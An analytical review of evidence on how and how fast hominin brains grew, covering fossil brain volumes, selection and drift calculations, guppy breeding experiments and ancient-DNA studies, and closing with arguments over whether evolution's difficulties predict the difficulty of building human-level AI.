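The average brain size of hominins could have increased because brains grew within each species, or because new species with larger brains replaced those with smaller ones. Gradual growth within species would suggest a long series of small improvements. Growth that came only with new species might mean that brain size stayed the same for long periods until something unusual happened.

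How much brain growth happened within species, rather than between them, depends on how researchers sort the fossils into species. For example, four skulls from successive periods might have volumes of 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,100 ml. If they all belong to one species, all 300 ml of growth happened within it. If the first two belong to one species and the last two to another, 200 ml of growth happened within species and 100 ml between them. If each skull belongs to a separate species, none of the growth happened within species.

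Du and colleagues addressed this by using two classifications. Growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the overall increase in the classification with fewer species, and 64% in the one with more. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained species of *Homo* and the disappearance of smaller-brained australopiths. Both were important around two million years ago, while growth within lineages dominated several later periods.

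Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls from the last seven million years. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different family trees, varying the skulls' dates and the species assigned to disputed skulls. Relative brain size increased over time within species. After allowing for this and for body mass, they found no additional trend from earlier species to later ones.

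They also found that growth was faster in later species. It was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest in Neanderthals. The correlation between a species' rate of growth and how recently it lived was 0.74.

This supports acceleration, but with some complications. Püschel and colleagues' model for testing acceleration fitted the data less well than their three other models, possibly because it was the only one that did not give each species its own rate of growth. The researchers also lacked individual body mass estimates for 184 of the 285 skulls, so they assigned them random values from the range for their species. The result for *Homo sapiens* is also hard to reconcile with raw brain volume, which shows no upward trend from the origin of our species to the end of the Ice Age.

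Tattersall and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion by comparing fossils region by region. Two East African skulls from about 1.6 million years ago held 848 and 804 ml. A skull from between 1.4 and 1.2 million years ago held 1,067 ml, but one from about 900,000 years ago held only 700 to 800 ml. If these fossils belong to one species, its brain size shows no upward trend over about 800,000 years. The next clear increase in Africa came with *Homo heidelbergensis*, about 600,000 years ago.

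In Java, brain volumes did rise within what most researchers call *Homo erectus*, from an average of 917 ml in the oldest group of skulls to 1,148 ml in the youngest. But Tattersall and colleagues suggest that the youngest group may be a separate species, in which case the rise did not happen within one species. They conclude that most increases, and possibly all of them, arrived with new species. They do not test this statistically, and anyone who divides a growing lineage into enough species will get the same result. Researchers who recognise too few species can make the opposite mistake and see growth within one species when a larger-brained species had replaced a smaller-brained one.

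Hubbe and Harvati's statistical test also favoured stability for overall braincase size, although size clearly rises in their data from early *Homo* to *Homo heidelbergensis*. The test could easily miss a real trend because it had only six groups of skulls in the *Homo sapiens* lineage and five in the Neanderthal lineage. When they left early *Homo* out of the Neanderthal lineage, the test instead favoured rapid bursts or growth towards an optimum.

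Overall, the two analyses that separate brain growth within species from growth between species support growth within species, and Ben-Dor and Barkai accept this conclusion. They add that both can have the same cause. A way of life that rewards larger brains can favour larger-brained individuals within each species and also make smaller-brained species more likely to die out.

Even if the increases did arrive with new species, this would not imply a sudden jump in the brain's design. A species that seems to appear all at once in the fossil record may have evolved over 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations, during which hundreds of small changes could have occurred.

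### Late species with small brains

Some hominins kept small brains until very recently. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of roughly 465 to 560 ml, when other African hominins had brains of about 1,400 ml. *Homo floresiensis*, the toolmaker from Flores, had a brain no larger than that of an australopith from three million years earlier.

Both species were small, at an estimated 42 kg for *Homo naledi* and 30 kg for *Homo floresiensis*. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* reports that their brains fit the pattern in the rest of the genus, where brain size increases more than proportionally with body size. The fitted line predicts about 440 ml for *Homo floresiensis*, close to the 417 ml of the only known skull. The fit is looser for *Homo naledi*, whose brains averaged 545 ml against a predicted value of nearly 690 ml. The pattern is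 based on only seven species, several of which lie about 20% above or below the line.

These brains may have shrunk or may always have been small. Animals often become smaller on islands, which may explain *Homo floresiensis*. Tattersall and colleagues think it more likely that both species came from lineages that had never evolved large brains, and they would remove both from the genus *Homo*. In either case, a larger brain was not worthwhile for every hominin. This fits Shulman's view that the value of intelligence depends on a species' way of life.

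Gingerich leaves these species out because they are clearly distinct from the line leading to modern humans, which makes sense for a study of human ancestors. But humans ended up with one of the largest brains of any hominin, so tracing their ancestry is bound to show growth, even if brains in most other lineages stayed the same size. The overall curve is therefore weak evidence of how often hominin lineages evolved larger brains. Püschel and colleagues included both species, and their main result did not change when they checked whether the two followed a different pattern from the rest.

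### What brain volume says about ability

Brain volume varies almost a thousandfold among primates, from less than 2 ml in mouse lemurs to well over 1,000 ml in humans. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that absolute volume predicts a primate species' cognitive ability better than measures that adjust for body size. Relative size is a better guide to the share of its resources that a species devotes to its brain.

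The acceleration they found is therefore mainly evidence about investment in brains. Raw volume is the better measure of whether ability was still increasing, and the evidence that its growth accelerated is weaker. In percentage terms, it grew at a fairly steady average rate, with long pauses.

Among people, brain volume is a poor predictor of IQ. The correlation is about 0.3, so brain size accounts for only about 9% of the variation in scores. *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* makes the stronger claim that the wide range of brain sizes in living people has no observable effect on cognitive ability, which is hard to reconcile with even a weak correlation.

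Brain size can be strongly related to intelligence across species even if the relationship is weak among people. Most people's brains are within 20% of the average size, so other differences between people can easily outweigh the effect of size. *Homo sapiens* brains are three times the size of *Australopithecus* brains, which is more like a difference between primate species, so the comparison across species is the better guide to hominin evolution.

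The brain's organisation changed as well as its size. The surface of the *Homo floresiensis* brain, for example, suggests that its cortex was organised differently from an ape's. But Miller and colleagues found that the human neocortex is about as large as expected for a primate, given the size of the rest of the brain. Total volume is therefore a reasonable measure of how much the neocortex grew, though not of how its wiring changed.

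There is also no agreed way to convert brain volume into intelligence. The table applies three possible conversion rules to Gingerich's fitted line, in which volume grows by 52% every million years. The gains in each column are scaled so that the first period's gain is 100.

| Period | Brain volume on the fitted line | Gain if every millilitre adds the same ability | Gain if every doubling adds the same ability | Gain if ability approaches a ceiling (1 − constant/volume) |
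|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 million years ago | 405 to 614 ml | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 to 1 million years ago | 614 to 931 ml | 152 | 100 | 66 |
| Last million years | 931 to 1,412 ml | 230 | 100 | 44 |

The same brain growth could have produced accelerating, steady or diminishing gains in intelligence. We can't yet tell which by comparing living primates. Larger-brained species tend to perform better, but this correlation doesn't show how much ability each extra millilitre of brain adds.

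## How much selection acted on hominin brains

Brain volumes and dates show how fast hominin brains grew, but not how much selection that growth took. Yudkowsky gives an extreme example. Suppose selection on brains became a thousand times as strong 1.8 million years ago, in the time of *Homo erectus*. The period since then would contain as much selection as 1.8 billion years at the old strength, about three times as long as animals have had brains. By his dates, the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years. If the later period added as much ability as the earlier step, each unit of selection achieved less than a five-hundredth as much as before, even though the fossils would show two steps of broadly similar length.

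Human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, but this similarity is weak evidence about how strong selection was. Even a thousandfold increase in selection might not produce a brain full of new parts because, Yudkowsky argues, complex parts have to evolve in sequence. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, selection can't spread B until A is common, and a mutation that needs both can't spread until both are common. Stronger selection shortens these delays and lets unrelated mutations spread at the same time, but a few hundred thousand generations are too few for very long sequences.

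### The smallest advantage that can spread

Yudkowsky's main argument against steeply diminishing returns is that evolution would have stalled if further improvements to the brain had added almost no fitness. The table gives the chance that a new mutation with fitness advantage *s* spreads through the population (2*s*) and the number of generations it takes to spread (2 ln(*N*)/*s*), assuming a population *N* of 10,000 and 25-year generations.

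| Advantage (*s*) | Chance of spreading | Time to spread | Most that could spread one after another in three million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6% | About 15,000 years | 195 |
| 0.01 | 2% | About 46,000 years | 65 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | About 460,000 years | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | About 4.6 million years | None |

A mutation with a fitness advantage of 0.001 would have had time to spread, but one with an advantage of 0.0001 would not. The fitness added by each mutation could therefore have fallen thirtyfold, from 0.03 to 0.001, and mutations would still have had time to spread, as long as many spread at once.

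The pace of progress gives a tighter limit than the time each mutation takes. Suppose each mutation adds ability *a*, and each unit of ability raises fitness by *g*, so that *s* = *ag*. Each new mutation has a 2*ag* chance of spreading and adds *a* if it does, so ability rises at a pace proportional to *a*²*g*. If *a* fell thirtyfold and *g* stayed the same, progress would become 900 times slower, and we would expect to notice that in the fossils and tools.

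Stronger selection could hide the slowdown. If *g* became a thousand times as large, *a* could fall by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) without changing the pace of progress. Each mutation's advantage would rise, perhaps from 0.001 to 0.032, so all of them would pass Yudkowsky's test. A tenfold increase in *g* could hide only a threefold fall in *a*. His formulas therefore limit how far returns could have diminished unnoticed, but the limit is fairly loose if selection became much stronger.

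Sexual selection, which Yudkowsky treats as an exception, could have a large effect. Suppose a mutation improves foraging enough to raise fitness by 0.1%, but also makes its bearer seem slightly cleverer than rivals and so adds 3% more offspring through extra matings. The mutation would spread about thirty times as fast as it would through better foraging alone. Ordinary competition can have a similar effect. A hominin who is slightly better at outwitting a rival may get all of the food they both want, or win the ally they both want.

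The limit also applies only to new mutations, but selection can act on variants that are already common. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome affect brain size, each copy of an enlarging variant adds 1 ml, and half of all copies are enlarging. If this share rises to 51%, average brain volume rises by 200 ml, even though no variant has spread to everyone and the selection on each one may have been tiny. Over millions of years, new mutations have to replace the variation that selection uses up, but they too can have very small effects.

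### The breeder's equation

For a trait that depends on many variants, biologists predict change with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the parents' average for a trait, weighted by their number of offspring, minus the average of their whole generation. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that comes from the kind of genetic differences that make children resemble their parents. For example, if the average brain in a generation is 1,000 ml, the parents' weighted average is 1,010 ml and heritability is 0.5, the next generation will average 1,005 ml.

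Hominin brains grew from about 450 to 1,350 ml in three million years, or 120,000 generations. If the standard deviation was always about 10% of the average, this tripling is about 11 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. That is roughly 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, which agrees with Gingerich's average. With a heritability of 0.5, the selection differential needed to be only about 0.0002 standard deviations per generation.

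This is very weak selection. When the average brain was 1,350 ml, parents' brains needed to be, on average, only 0.025 ml (about half a drop of water) larger than the population average. That difference would have arisen if the smallest-brained individual in every 23,000 had failed to breed and brain size had otherwise had no effect on breeding. In a population of 10,000, that is less than one individual every two generations.

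Selection on wild animals is usually far stronger than it was on hominin brains. *Evolving a Field* (Roseman and Auerbach 2026) reports that, for body size and shape in wild populations, a 1% increase in a trait goes with about a 0.3% increase in fitness on average. For brain size, this would be a selection differential of about 0.03 standard deviations. If selection that strong had always favoured larger brains, and heritability had stayed at 0.5, brains would have tripled in about 18,000 years.

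By the same calculation, if net selection for brain size had become a thousand times as strong, brains should have grown about a thousand times as fast, but they did not. A large increase in selection could have occurred without much faster brain growth only if it favoured better wiring instead of size, or if something else almost cancelled its effect on size.

### Selection or chance

Since so little selection was needed, brains might have grown through genetic drift alone. Drift is random change in how common each genetic variant is, caused by chance differences in who has children, and it is stronger in small populations. The biologist Russell Lande worked out how far drift can move a trait's average. If many populations start out identical and drift separately for *t* generations, the variance among their averages, on a logarithmic scale, is *et*/*N*. Here *e* measures the heritable variation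 in the trait, and *N* is the effective population size, which is smaller when chance acts more strongly.

Roseman and Auerbach applied this method to brain volume over about 74,000 generations, with an *e* of 0.009 and an effective population of 5,000. This gives a variance of 0.133 and a standard deviation of 0.365, so drift alone would leave about two thirds of populations within a factor of 1.4 of their original brain size. The growth in the fossils was 3.4 standard deviations from what drift predicts, which should happen by chance about once in 2,200 cases. A second version of the test, which allows for a steady supply of new mutations, gave 2.1 standard deviations, or about one case in 50.

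Both results point to selection, but they depend on population size. If the effective population was only 1,250, the spread from drift doubles and the 3.4 falls to 1.7, which is not strong evidence of selection. If it was 21,000, the figure rises to about 7. *Characterizing the Evolutionary Path(s) to Early Homo* uses 21,000 in a similar test of skull measurements and reports signs of selection on the way from *Australopithecus africanus* to early *Homo*, though the result is uncertain because the fossil samples are small.

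Hubbe and Harvati's 2026 study seems to support the opposite conclusion. For the main change in braincase shape along the *Homo sapiens* line, they found 96% of the statistical support for random change and less than 4% for steady directional selection. But they estimated the pace of random change from the skulls, whereas Lande's method calculates how fast drift could go. Skull shape can therefore fit their random model and still change much faster than drift alone allows, for instance if selection keeps changing direction.

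Hubbe and Harvati's comparison also penalised the directional model for having an extra parameter. They say the model would have fitted the main trends better without this penalty. Their measurements come from the outside of the skull, where features such as the brow affect the results. The study is good evidence against one constant push towards larger brains, but it doesn't show that chance produced most of the growth.

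### Why the net pace was so slow

A slow response to selection could mean that larger brains were difficult to evolve, perhaps because useful heritable variation was scarce. Or variation may have been plentiful, but the extra energy a larger brain uses cancelled most of its benefit. Selection may also have favoured larger brains in one century and smaller ones in the next.

Roseman and Auerbach find that the strength of selection needed to explain the fossils depends greatly on the timescale. It is 0.01 over intervals of 40,000 generations, far below the average of 0.3 for wild populations, but 1.67 when calculated from Gingerich's estimate of change in a single generation. They attribute most of the difference to short-term changes that cancelled out. They warn that both figures are probably too high, because the rates include decreases in size as well as increases.

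Selection may also have differed in intensity between species, which is how Püschel and colleagues interpret the different rates of brain growth within hominin species. That is plausible, but if they are right, we can't use those rates alone to find out whether returns diminished. A species whose brain grew quickly may have been under strong selection, or may have had easier improvements available. To tell these apart, we would need a measure of selection that doesn't come from the growth itself.

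The energy that larger brains need creates a similar problem. Suppose the benefits of greater ability pushed brain size up by 0.03 standard deviations per generation and the energy demands pushed it down by slightly less, leaving a net selection differential of about 0.0002. Over 120,000 generations, selection for ability adds up to 3,600 standard deviations, but net selection adds up to only about 22. The fossils would look the same whether selection for ability had been 160 times as strong as net selection or equal to it. Tripling the brain therefore took an enormous amount of selection if we count all selection for ability, but very little if we count only net selection.

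Brains can evolve to be larger even when selection doesn't directly favour brain size. In the computer model of *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, selection acts directly only on the number of egg-producing follicles in the ovaries, which determines fertility. Brain size also increases because development links the two traits genetically. In a later account of this work, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles trace the brain's expansion in the model to a difficult environment and to cumulative culture, which makes the returns on learning diminish less steeply. In this model, those returns improved during hominin evolution because there was more worth learning. The result depends on assumptions about energy and learning, but it shows why direct selection on brain size may be the wrong quantity to add up.

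### Breeding guppies for larger brains

An experiment on guppies tested whether scarce variation limits brain size and measured the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) summarise the results and defend them against critics in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

*Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes a breeding experiment that began with three groups of 75 pairs. Weighing a guppy's brain requires dissecting the fish, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents and weighing their brains. In each group, they bred one line from the offspring of the quarter of pairs with the largest brains for their body size, and another from the offspring of the quarter with the smallest.

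*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the large-brained and small-brained lines differed in relative brain size by 9% after two generations of selection. If both sets of lines contributed equally, brain size changed by a little over 2% per generation, roughly 2,500 times as fast as in hominins. At that rate, a brain would triple in size in about 50 generations. Such a large change in two generations indicates that the variation already existed.

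Selection was also about 5,000 times as strong as needed to produce the hominin trend. Choosing the top quarter of pairs gives a selection differential of about 0.9 standard deviations, if the partners' brain sizes are unrelated.

Kotrschal and colleagues then tested whether the larger-brained fish learned better. They placed cards with two or four symbols at either end of a tank and put food beside one of the two numbers. After training, they showed the cards without food and recorded which way each fish swam first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

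Two critics, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, suggested that the fish might have differed in hunger, eyesight or a preference for four symbols rather than in learning ability. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that all the fish ate every day during training, and that large-brained and small-brained fish accepted a new food about equally often. Untrained fish from the same lines did not differ significantly in their choices. If one kind had relied more on sight, the researchers would have expected the relative sizes of brain regions to differ, but they found no difference. In a further experiment, large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to females.

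The replies address the most obvious alternative explanations, although a few learning tasks are a narrow test of intelligence. The results suggest that a larger brain increased ability but reduced the number of young, at least in a tank with food provided and no predators. In those conditions, natural selection would have opposed the breeders' selection for larger brains. If the same was true of hominins for much of their history, their brains could have grown slowly even with no shortage of variation.

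The benefit of a larger brain also depends on the animal's way of life. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports this difference between the sexes in the same selection lines. In males, the genes that enlarge the brain also affect sexual traits, so females choosing mates by those traits could change brain size without preferring intelligence. This would make it even harder to estimate from brain size how strongly selection acted on intelligence.

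The lines can show how the response to selection changes over time, although so far only over a few generations. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a 13.6% difference in relative brain size in the fourth generation. At the original pace, three rounds of selection would produce a difference of 13.5% and four rounds 18%, so whether the increase had slowed depends on how many rounds came before the measurement. In the fifth generation, the difference was about 12.5%.

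The tripling of brain size in hominins is a far larger change than the 9% difference in fish. Existing variants can supply the first few standard deviations of change, but further growth requires new mutations, which might become harder to find. The experiment makes it unlikely that a shortage of variation explains slow growth in any one period, but it doesn't rule out a shortage over millions of years.

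### What genomes show about hominin selection

Genomes offer evidence of selection that doesn't depend on fossil skulls. Researchers have compared human DNA with that of chimpanzees and other animals, and found stretches that barely changed for tens of millions of years and then changed quickly in the human lineage. *Forces Shaping the Fastest Evolving Regions in the Human Genome* identifies 202 of these "human accelerated regions". Most do not code for proteins, and many lie near genes that regulate other genes. The fastest-changing one produces a small RNA that is active while the neocortex develops.

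These regions fit the idea that evolution adjusted how the brain grows without redesigning it. But their number does not measure selection on intelligence. Many have unknown effects, and some may have changed because of biased gene conversion, in which DNA repair favours certain letters of the genetic code whether or not they help the animal.

Most of the changes are old. *Analysis of Human Accelerated DNA Regions Using Archaic Hominin Genomes* found that only 8% of them are missing from Neanderthals and Denisovans, another group of extinct hominins, so the rest were probably already present in the ancestor we share with them. This agrees with the fossils, which show that Neanderthals had brains as large as ours. The changes also cluster in time, which suggests that these regions evolved in bursts and that the amount of selection per million years varied.

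*Genes with human-specific features* surveys more than 850 genes that other researchers reported as having features found only in humans, and finds that many affect the brain, immunity or metabolism. If selection was also changing immunity and metabolism, only part of it was acting on the brain. But a survey of published work partly reflects what scientists chose to study, so we can't use it to determine how selection was divided among these traits.

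*The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* dates human genetic variants and describes two periods in which many arose, one from about 2.9 million to 300,000 years ago and another from then until about 2,000 years ago. Variants linked to intelligence and brain size tend to be younger than those linked to other traits. These dates are a poor guide to when selection was strongest, because the method relies on variants that still differ between living people. It would miss a mutation that greatly improved the brain of *Homo erectus* and spread to everyone.

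The main obstacle in all these studies is that once everyone has a mutation, it looks much the same whether its advantage was 3% or 0.1%. A mutation that spread recently leaves a trace, because it carried neighbouring DNA along with it and reduced variation nearby, but that trace fades over a few hundred thousand years. So for most of the period in which hominin brains grew, researchers can tell from genomes which DNA changed but not how strongly selection favoured the change.

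### The claim of a hundredfold acceleration

In 2007, the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues used DNA from living people to argue that human evolution had sped up greatly. They attributed this partly to population growth, since a larger population produces more new mutations. Yudkowsky was "shocked" by the claim, which he described as a possible hundredfold increase in the rate of genetic change since farming began. He noted that much of this change might concern milk, wheat and skin colour rather than intelligence.

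Other studies at the time also found many signs of recent selection. *Localizing Recent Adaptive Evolution in the Human Genome* (Williamson, Hubisz and colleagues, 2007) reported 101 regions with very strong evidence of a recent selective sweep, the spread of a favoured variant through a population. Later work made complete sweeps by new mutations look much rarer. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* describes single-gene sweeps as rare in recent human history and suggests that selection on many variants at once may be more common.

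Old sweeps may also be harder to detect than recent ones, which would make any acceleration look larger than it was. *Admixture has obscured signals of historical hard sweeps in humans* (Souilmi, Tobler and colleagues, 2022) argues that mixing between populations has hidden some old sweeps. When people without a favoured variant join a population in which everyone has it, the variant no longer appears to have spread to everyone.

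Ancient DNA has since revived part of the original idea. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) found that selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* presents this as a general acceleration. The finding does not confirm the hundredfold figure, and the study found no matching increase in selection on mental traits.

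Even if human evolution did accelerate a hundredfold, we could learn little from that about how hominin brains grew, because they had reached their present size before the acceleration began. Over the 10,000 years since farming began, the acceleration would amount to a million years of change at the earlier rate.

### Ancient DNA and polygenic scores

Ancient DNA lets researchers follow a variant through time instead of inferring its history from living people. David Reich's group at Harvard has produced the largest studies. *Pervasive findings of directional selection* (2024) used DNA from 8,433 ancient people and reported 347 places in the genome under selection. By 2026, Akbari and colleagues had raised these numbers to 15,836 people and 479 places. These people lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. At each place, the researchers tested whether a variant had consistently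 become more or less common in a way that ancestry couldn't explain.

The typical selection coefficient was 0.86%. In a population of 10,000, a new mutation with that advantage would take about 54,000 years to spread to everyone. If selection this widespread and this strong had continued since modern humans left Africa, populations today should differ completely at many of these places in the genome, but they do so at very few. Akbari and colleagues conclude that selection must have changed direction or strength. For example, one variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies rose from almost nothing to a frequency of 9% between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3%.

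This is direct evidence for shifting selection, though mainly on immunity. It supports the idea that a trait can be under strong selection much of the time and still change slowly in the long run. The study attributes only about 2% of all changes in variant frequency to consistent directional selection. Most of the rest came from chance, migration and fluctuating selection.

Other methods find fewer cases. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from five parts of the world and found 31 cases. Even in Europe, where they had the most data, their method would miss about half of variants with a 2% advantage, so it probably missed many weaker cases. They say it is unresolved how accurately researchers can identify these weaker cases.

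Researchers study intelligence with polygenic scores, which add up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today. Akbari and colleagues found that the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The scores for household income and years of schooling also rose. The researchers found no signal for brain volume.

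The effect was spread thinly across the genome. Depending on the trait, the signal disappeared only after 449 to 1,056 places were removed from the analysis. Yudkowsky's limit applies to new mutations, so it does not cover selection on so many common variants.

The increase is about 0.002 standard deviations per generation, some 20 times the average pace of hominin brain growth. But a rise of one standard deviation in the score corresponds to a smaller rise in intelligence. If the score accounted for a tenth of the variation in test results, for example, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations would correspond to about 3.5 IQ points, and only if the variants had the same effects in the past. Selection also can't have continued at this pace for three million years, because it would have raised the score by more than 200 standard deviations.

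Polygenic scores have misled researchers before. Differences in ancestry can coincide with differences in diet, schooling or wealth, and researchers may wrongly attribute the resulting differences in a trait to genetic variants. This problem is called population stratification. According to *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, scientists spent years reporting that selection had changed height in Europe, then discovered in 2019 that stratification explained all or nearly all of the result.

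Akbari and colleagues addressed this risk. In their data, the score for height showed a very strong trend that disappeared once they corrected for ancestry. The signal for schooling remained when they used variants identified in East Asians, whose ancestry follows unrelated patterns. It was also present, though much weaker, in data that compare members of the same family. These results make a simple ancestry error less likely.

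We can't tell from these scores which trait selection favoured. Most of the societies in the study had no intelligence tests or schools. The variants that raise the scores overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and changed the scores as a side effect. Selection can also reverse direction, as it did in Iceland during the last century, when it lowered the score for schooling.

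*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a similar rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient people from western Eurasia. A separate score, based on fast-evolving DNA linked to language, stayed flat throughout. Selection on those language variants may have largely finished earlier. Both studies cover the same part of the world, so the second is only a limited check on the first.

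If the rise in cognitive scores reflects selection on ability, ability was still improving while skulls stayed the same size or shrank, so the end of brain growth would not mean that selection for intelligence had ended. But this evidence is too uncertain to rely on heavily, and it covers about half a percent of the time since brains began their main growth.

### Measuring ability gained per unit of selection

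It would be much easier to tell whether returns diminished if we knew how much ability hominins gained per unit of selection at several dates. The table shows three possible histories, using invented figures for three periods of equal length. In each history, ability rises by 10 units per period, so all three could leave similar fossils.

| Period | Selection if returns are accelerating | Selection if returns are constant | Selection if returns are diminishing |
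|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Third | 25 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Ability gained per unit of selection in the third period | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Filling in such a table for real hominins would require a common scale of ability for species that no one can test, and an estimate of how many more offspring the more able members of each population had. That estimate would have to separate the benefits of ability from the drawbacks of a larger brain, because the same net growth could result from 22 units of selection or 3,600.

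Selection on the brains of early hominins is hard to measure, because skulls don't show how many children a person had and ancient DNA doesn't go back far enough. In The Debrief's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, Reich calls the time between one and two million years ago the most important period in human evolution and accepts that ancient DNA may not reach it. Studies of more recent people can measure selection much better, but they cover a time after most of the change in brain size.

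A breeding experiment avoids these problems, because the breeder chooses how much selection to apply. Ngo's imaginary monkey breeder could collect all the necessary figures, but it would take centuries. With guppies, researchers could select directly for learning, apply the same selection for dozens of generations, and give every generation the same tests. If each round added less ability than the last, they could cross the lines with fresh stock to restore the lost variation. If progress then sped up again, that would show the fish had only run short of useful variants, but if it stayed slow, that would suggest their brains had become harder to improve.

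## Whether what evolution found easy is easy for AI developers

Even if biologists could measure how much ability hominins gained per unit of selection, they would learn only how hard those gains were for natural selection. AI developers do not wait for mutations or judge their systems by how many offspring they leave, so a step that was easy for evolution might be hard for them, or the reverse. Any argument from hominins to AI therefore needs a reason to think that steps that were easy for evolution also tend to be easy for AI developers.

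### Engineers against natural selection

Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find intelligence easier to improve than evolution did, at every level. He doesn't expect the difficulty to change from level to level in the same way for both.

Most useful mutations disappear before they can spread, and the rest spread slowly. Yudkowsky compares this to a car industry that had only a 4% chance of adopting each 2% improvement to the engine, and took a thousand generations when it did.

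Engineers can also reach designs that natural selection almost never produces. A freely rotating wheel is highly efficient, and cells have one in the molecule that makes most of their chemical fuel. But wheels have evolved only a handful of times, because a partly evolved wheel is no use to an animal, whereas an engineer can picture the finished wheel and work backwards.

The wheel supports only part of the claim. It shows that engineers can do something evolution rarely does, but Yudkowsky's argument requires them to do everything that evolution did with less effort. Cells, for example, make complete copies of themselves, and he noted in 2013 that engineers had not yet built a fully self-replicating machine.

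In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom point out that the same premise depends on optimism about engineers, and that the evidence for this optimism has to come from outside evolution. They add that anyone optimistic enough doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for blind search. The argument is therefore most useful to people with moderate confidence in AI research.

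### Eighty years, then ninety

Suppose engineers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, and it is still not clever enough to help with its own development. Yudkowsky would be astonished if they then needed another 90 years to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer to get to *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us.

The table compares his example with evolution, using Hanson's date of 600 million years ago for the first animal brains.

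| Stage | Time evolution took | Time engineers take in the example | Engineers' advantage | Time engineers would take with a constant advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First brains to *Homo erectus* | 598 million years | 80 years | 7.5 million times faster | 80 years |
| *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* | 1.8 million years | 90 years | 20,000 times faster | 3 months |

In the example, engineers are much faster than evolution at both stages, so their curve stays below evolution's, as Yudkowsky predicts. But the second stage takes them longer than the first, which shows that a lower curve can have a different shape. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself and accepts that it describes a possible world.

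He replies that such a world is improbable, because nothing we have observed suggests that particular irregularity. He also compares the chimpanzee brain to a cake and the human additions to icing. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, so he argues that engineers who had built the chimpanzee structures should not need 90 years to add the human ones.

This reply assumes that engineers would build something like a *Homo erectus* on the way to human-level AI, which they haven't done. Language models learned grammar and a good deal of science from text, but they lack much of what an ape can do with its hands and eyes. AI developers have therefore produced many of the abilities that evolved last and few of the older ones. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. If he learned that the second stage had taken as long as the first, he would conclude that engineers had matched the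 performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one, using a method that didn't carry over to human abilities. He gives chess programs as an example of such a method.

He also concedes that the relation between the two curves is "bound to be irregular somewhere". Developers have taken such a different route from evolution that we have less reason to expect a constant advantage than if they were copying animals in order. But the irregularity could also make the last stage even easier for them than the table suggests.

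### How genes and gradient descent search

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. The network makes a prediction and a program measures the error. The program then uses backpropagation to calculate whether slightly raising or slightly lowering each adjustable number in the network would reduce the error. It adjusts all the numbers together and repeats the process.

Natural selection gets much less information from each trial than AI developers do. An animal carries thousands of genetic variants at once, and its number of offspring gives little indication of which ones helped. Mutations also don't tend to occur where they would be useful.

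To get a rough idea of the difference, suppose a design has a million adjustable numbers and we change them all slightly at random. Half of such changes make the design worse. The other half improve it, but on average by only about 1/1,250 as much as a gradient step of the same size. With a billion numbers, the fraction falls to about 1/40,000. Evolution does better than this comparison implies, because it tests many animals at once and sexual reproduction can combine useful variants from different parents.

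Gradient descent works only if a program can calculate the network's error and that error changes smoothly as the network's parameters change. It doesn't choose the network's structure, training data or goal. Developers find these largely by experiment, so this part of their work is closer to evolution's trial and error.

The genome plays a role similar to that of an AI system's design and training method. It has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 10^14 connections. Genes set out how a brain grows and learns, and experience then shapes much of its wiring. Gradient descent is therefore most like learning within a lifetime, while evolution is more like research on better designs and training methods. If so, the efficiency of gradient descent doesn't by itself make that research easy.

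Still, developers can search for designs more efficiently than evolution could. Pope, who argues that cultural transmission explains the human surge, notes that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Evolution had no similar way to test a variant in a small animal before it appeared in a large one.

### How much searching evolution did

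Evolution made up for its inefficiency with an enormous number of trials. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. They estimate how much computing power a developer would need to repeat the relevant part of this search.

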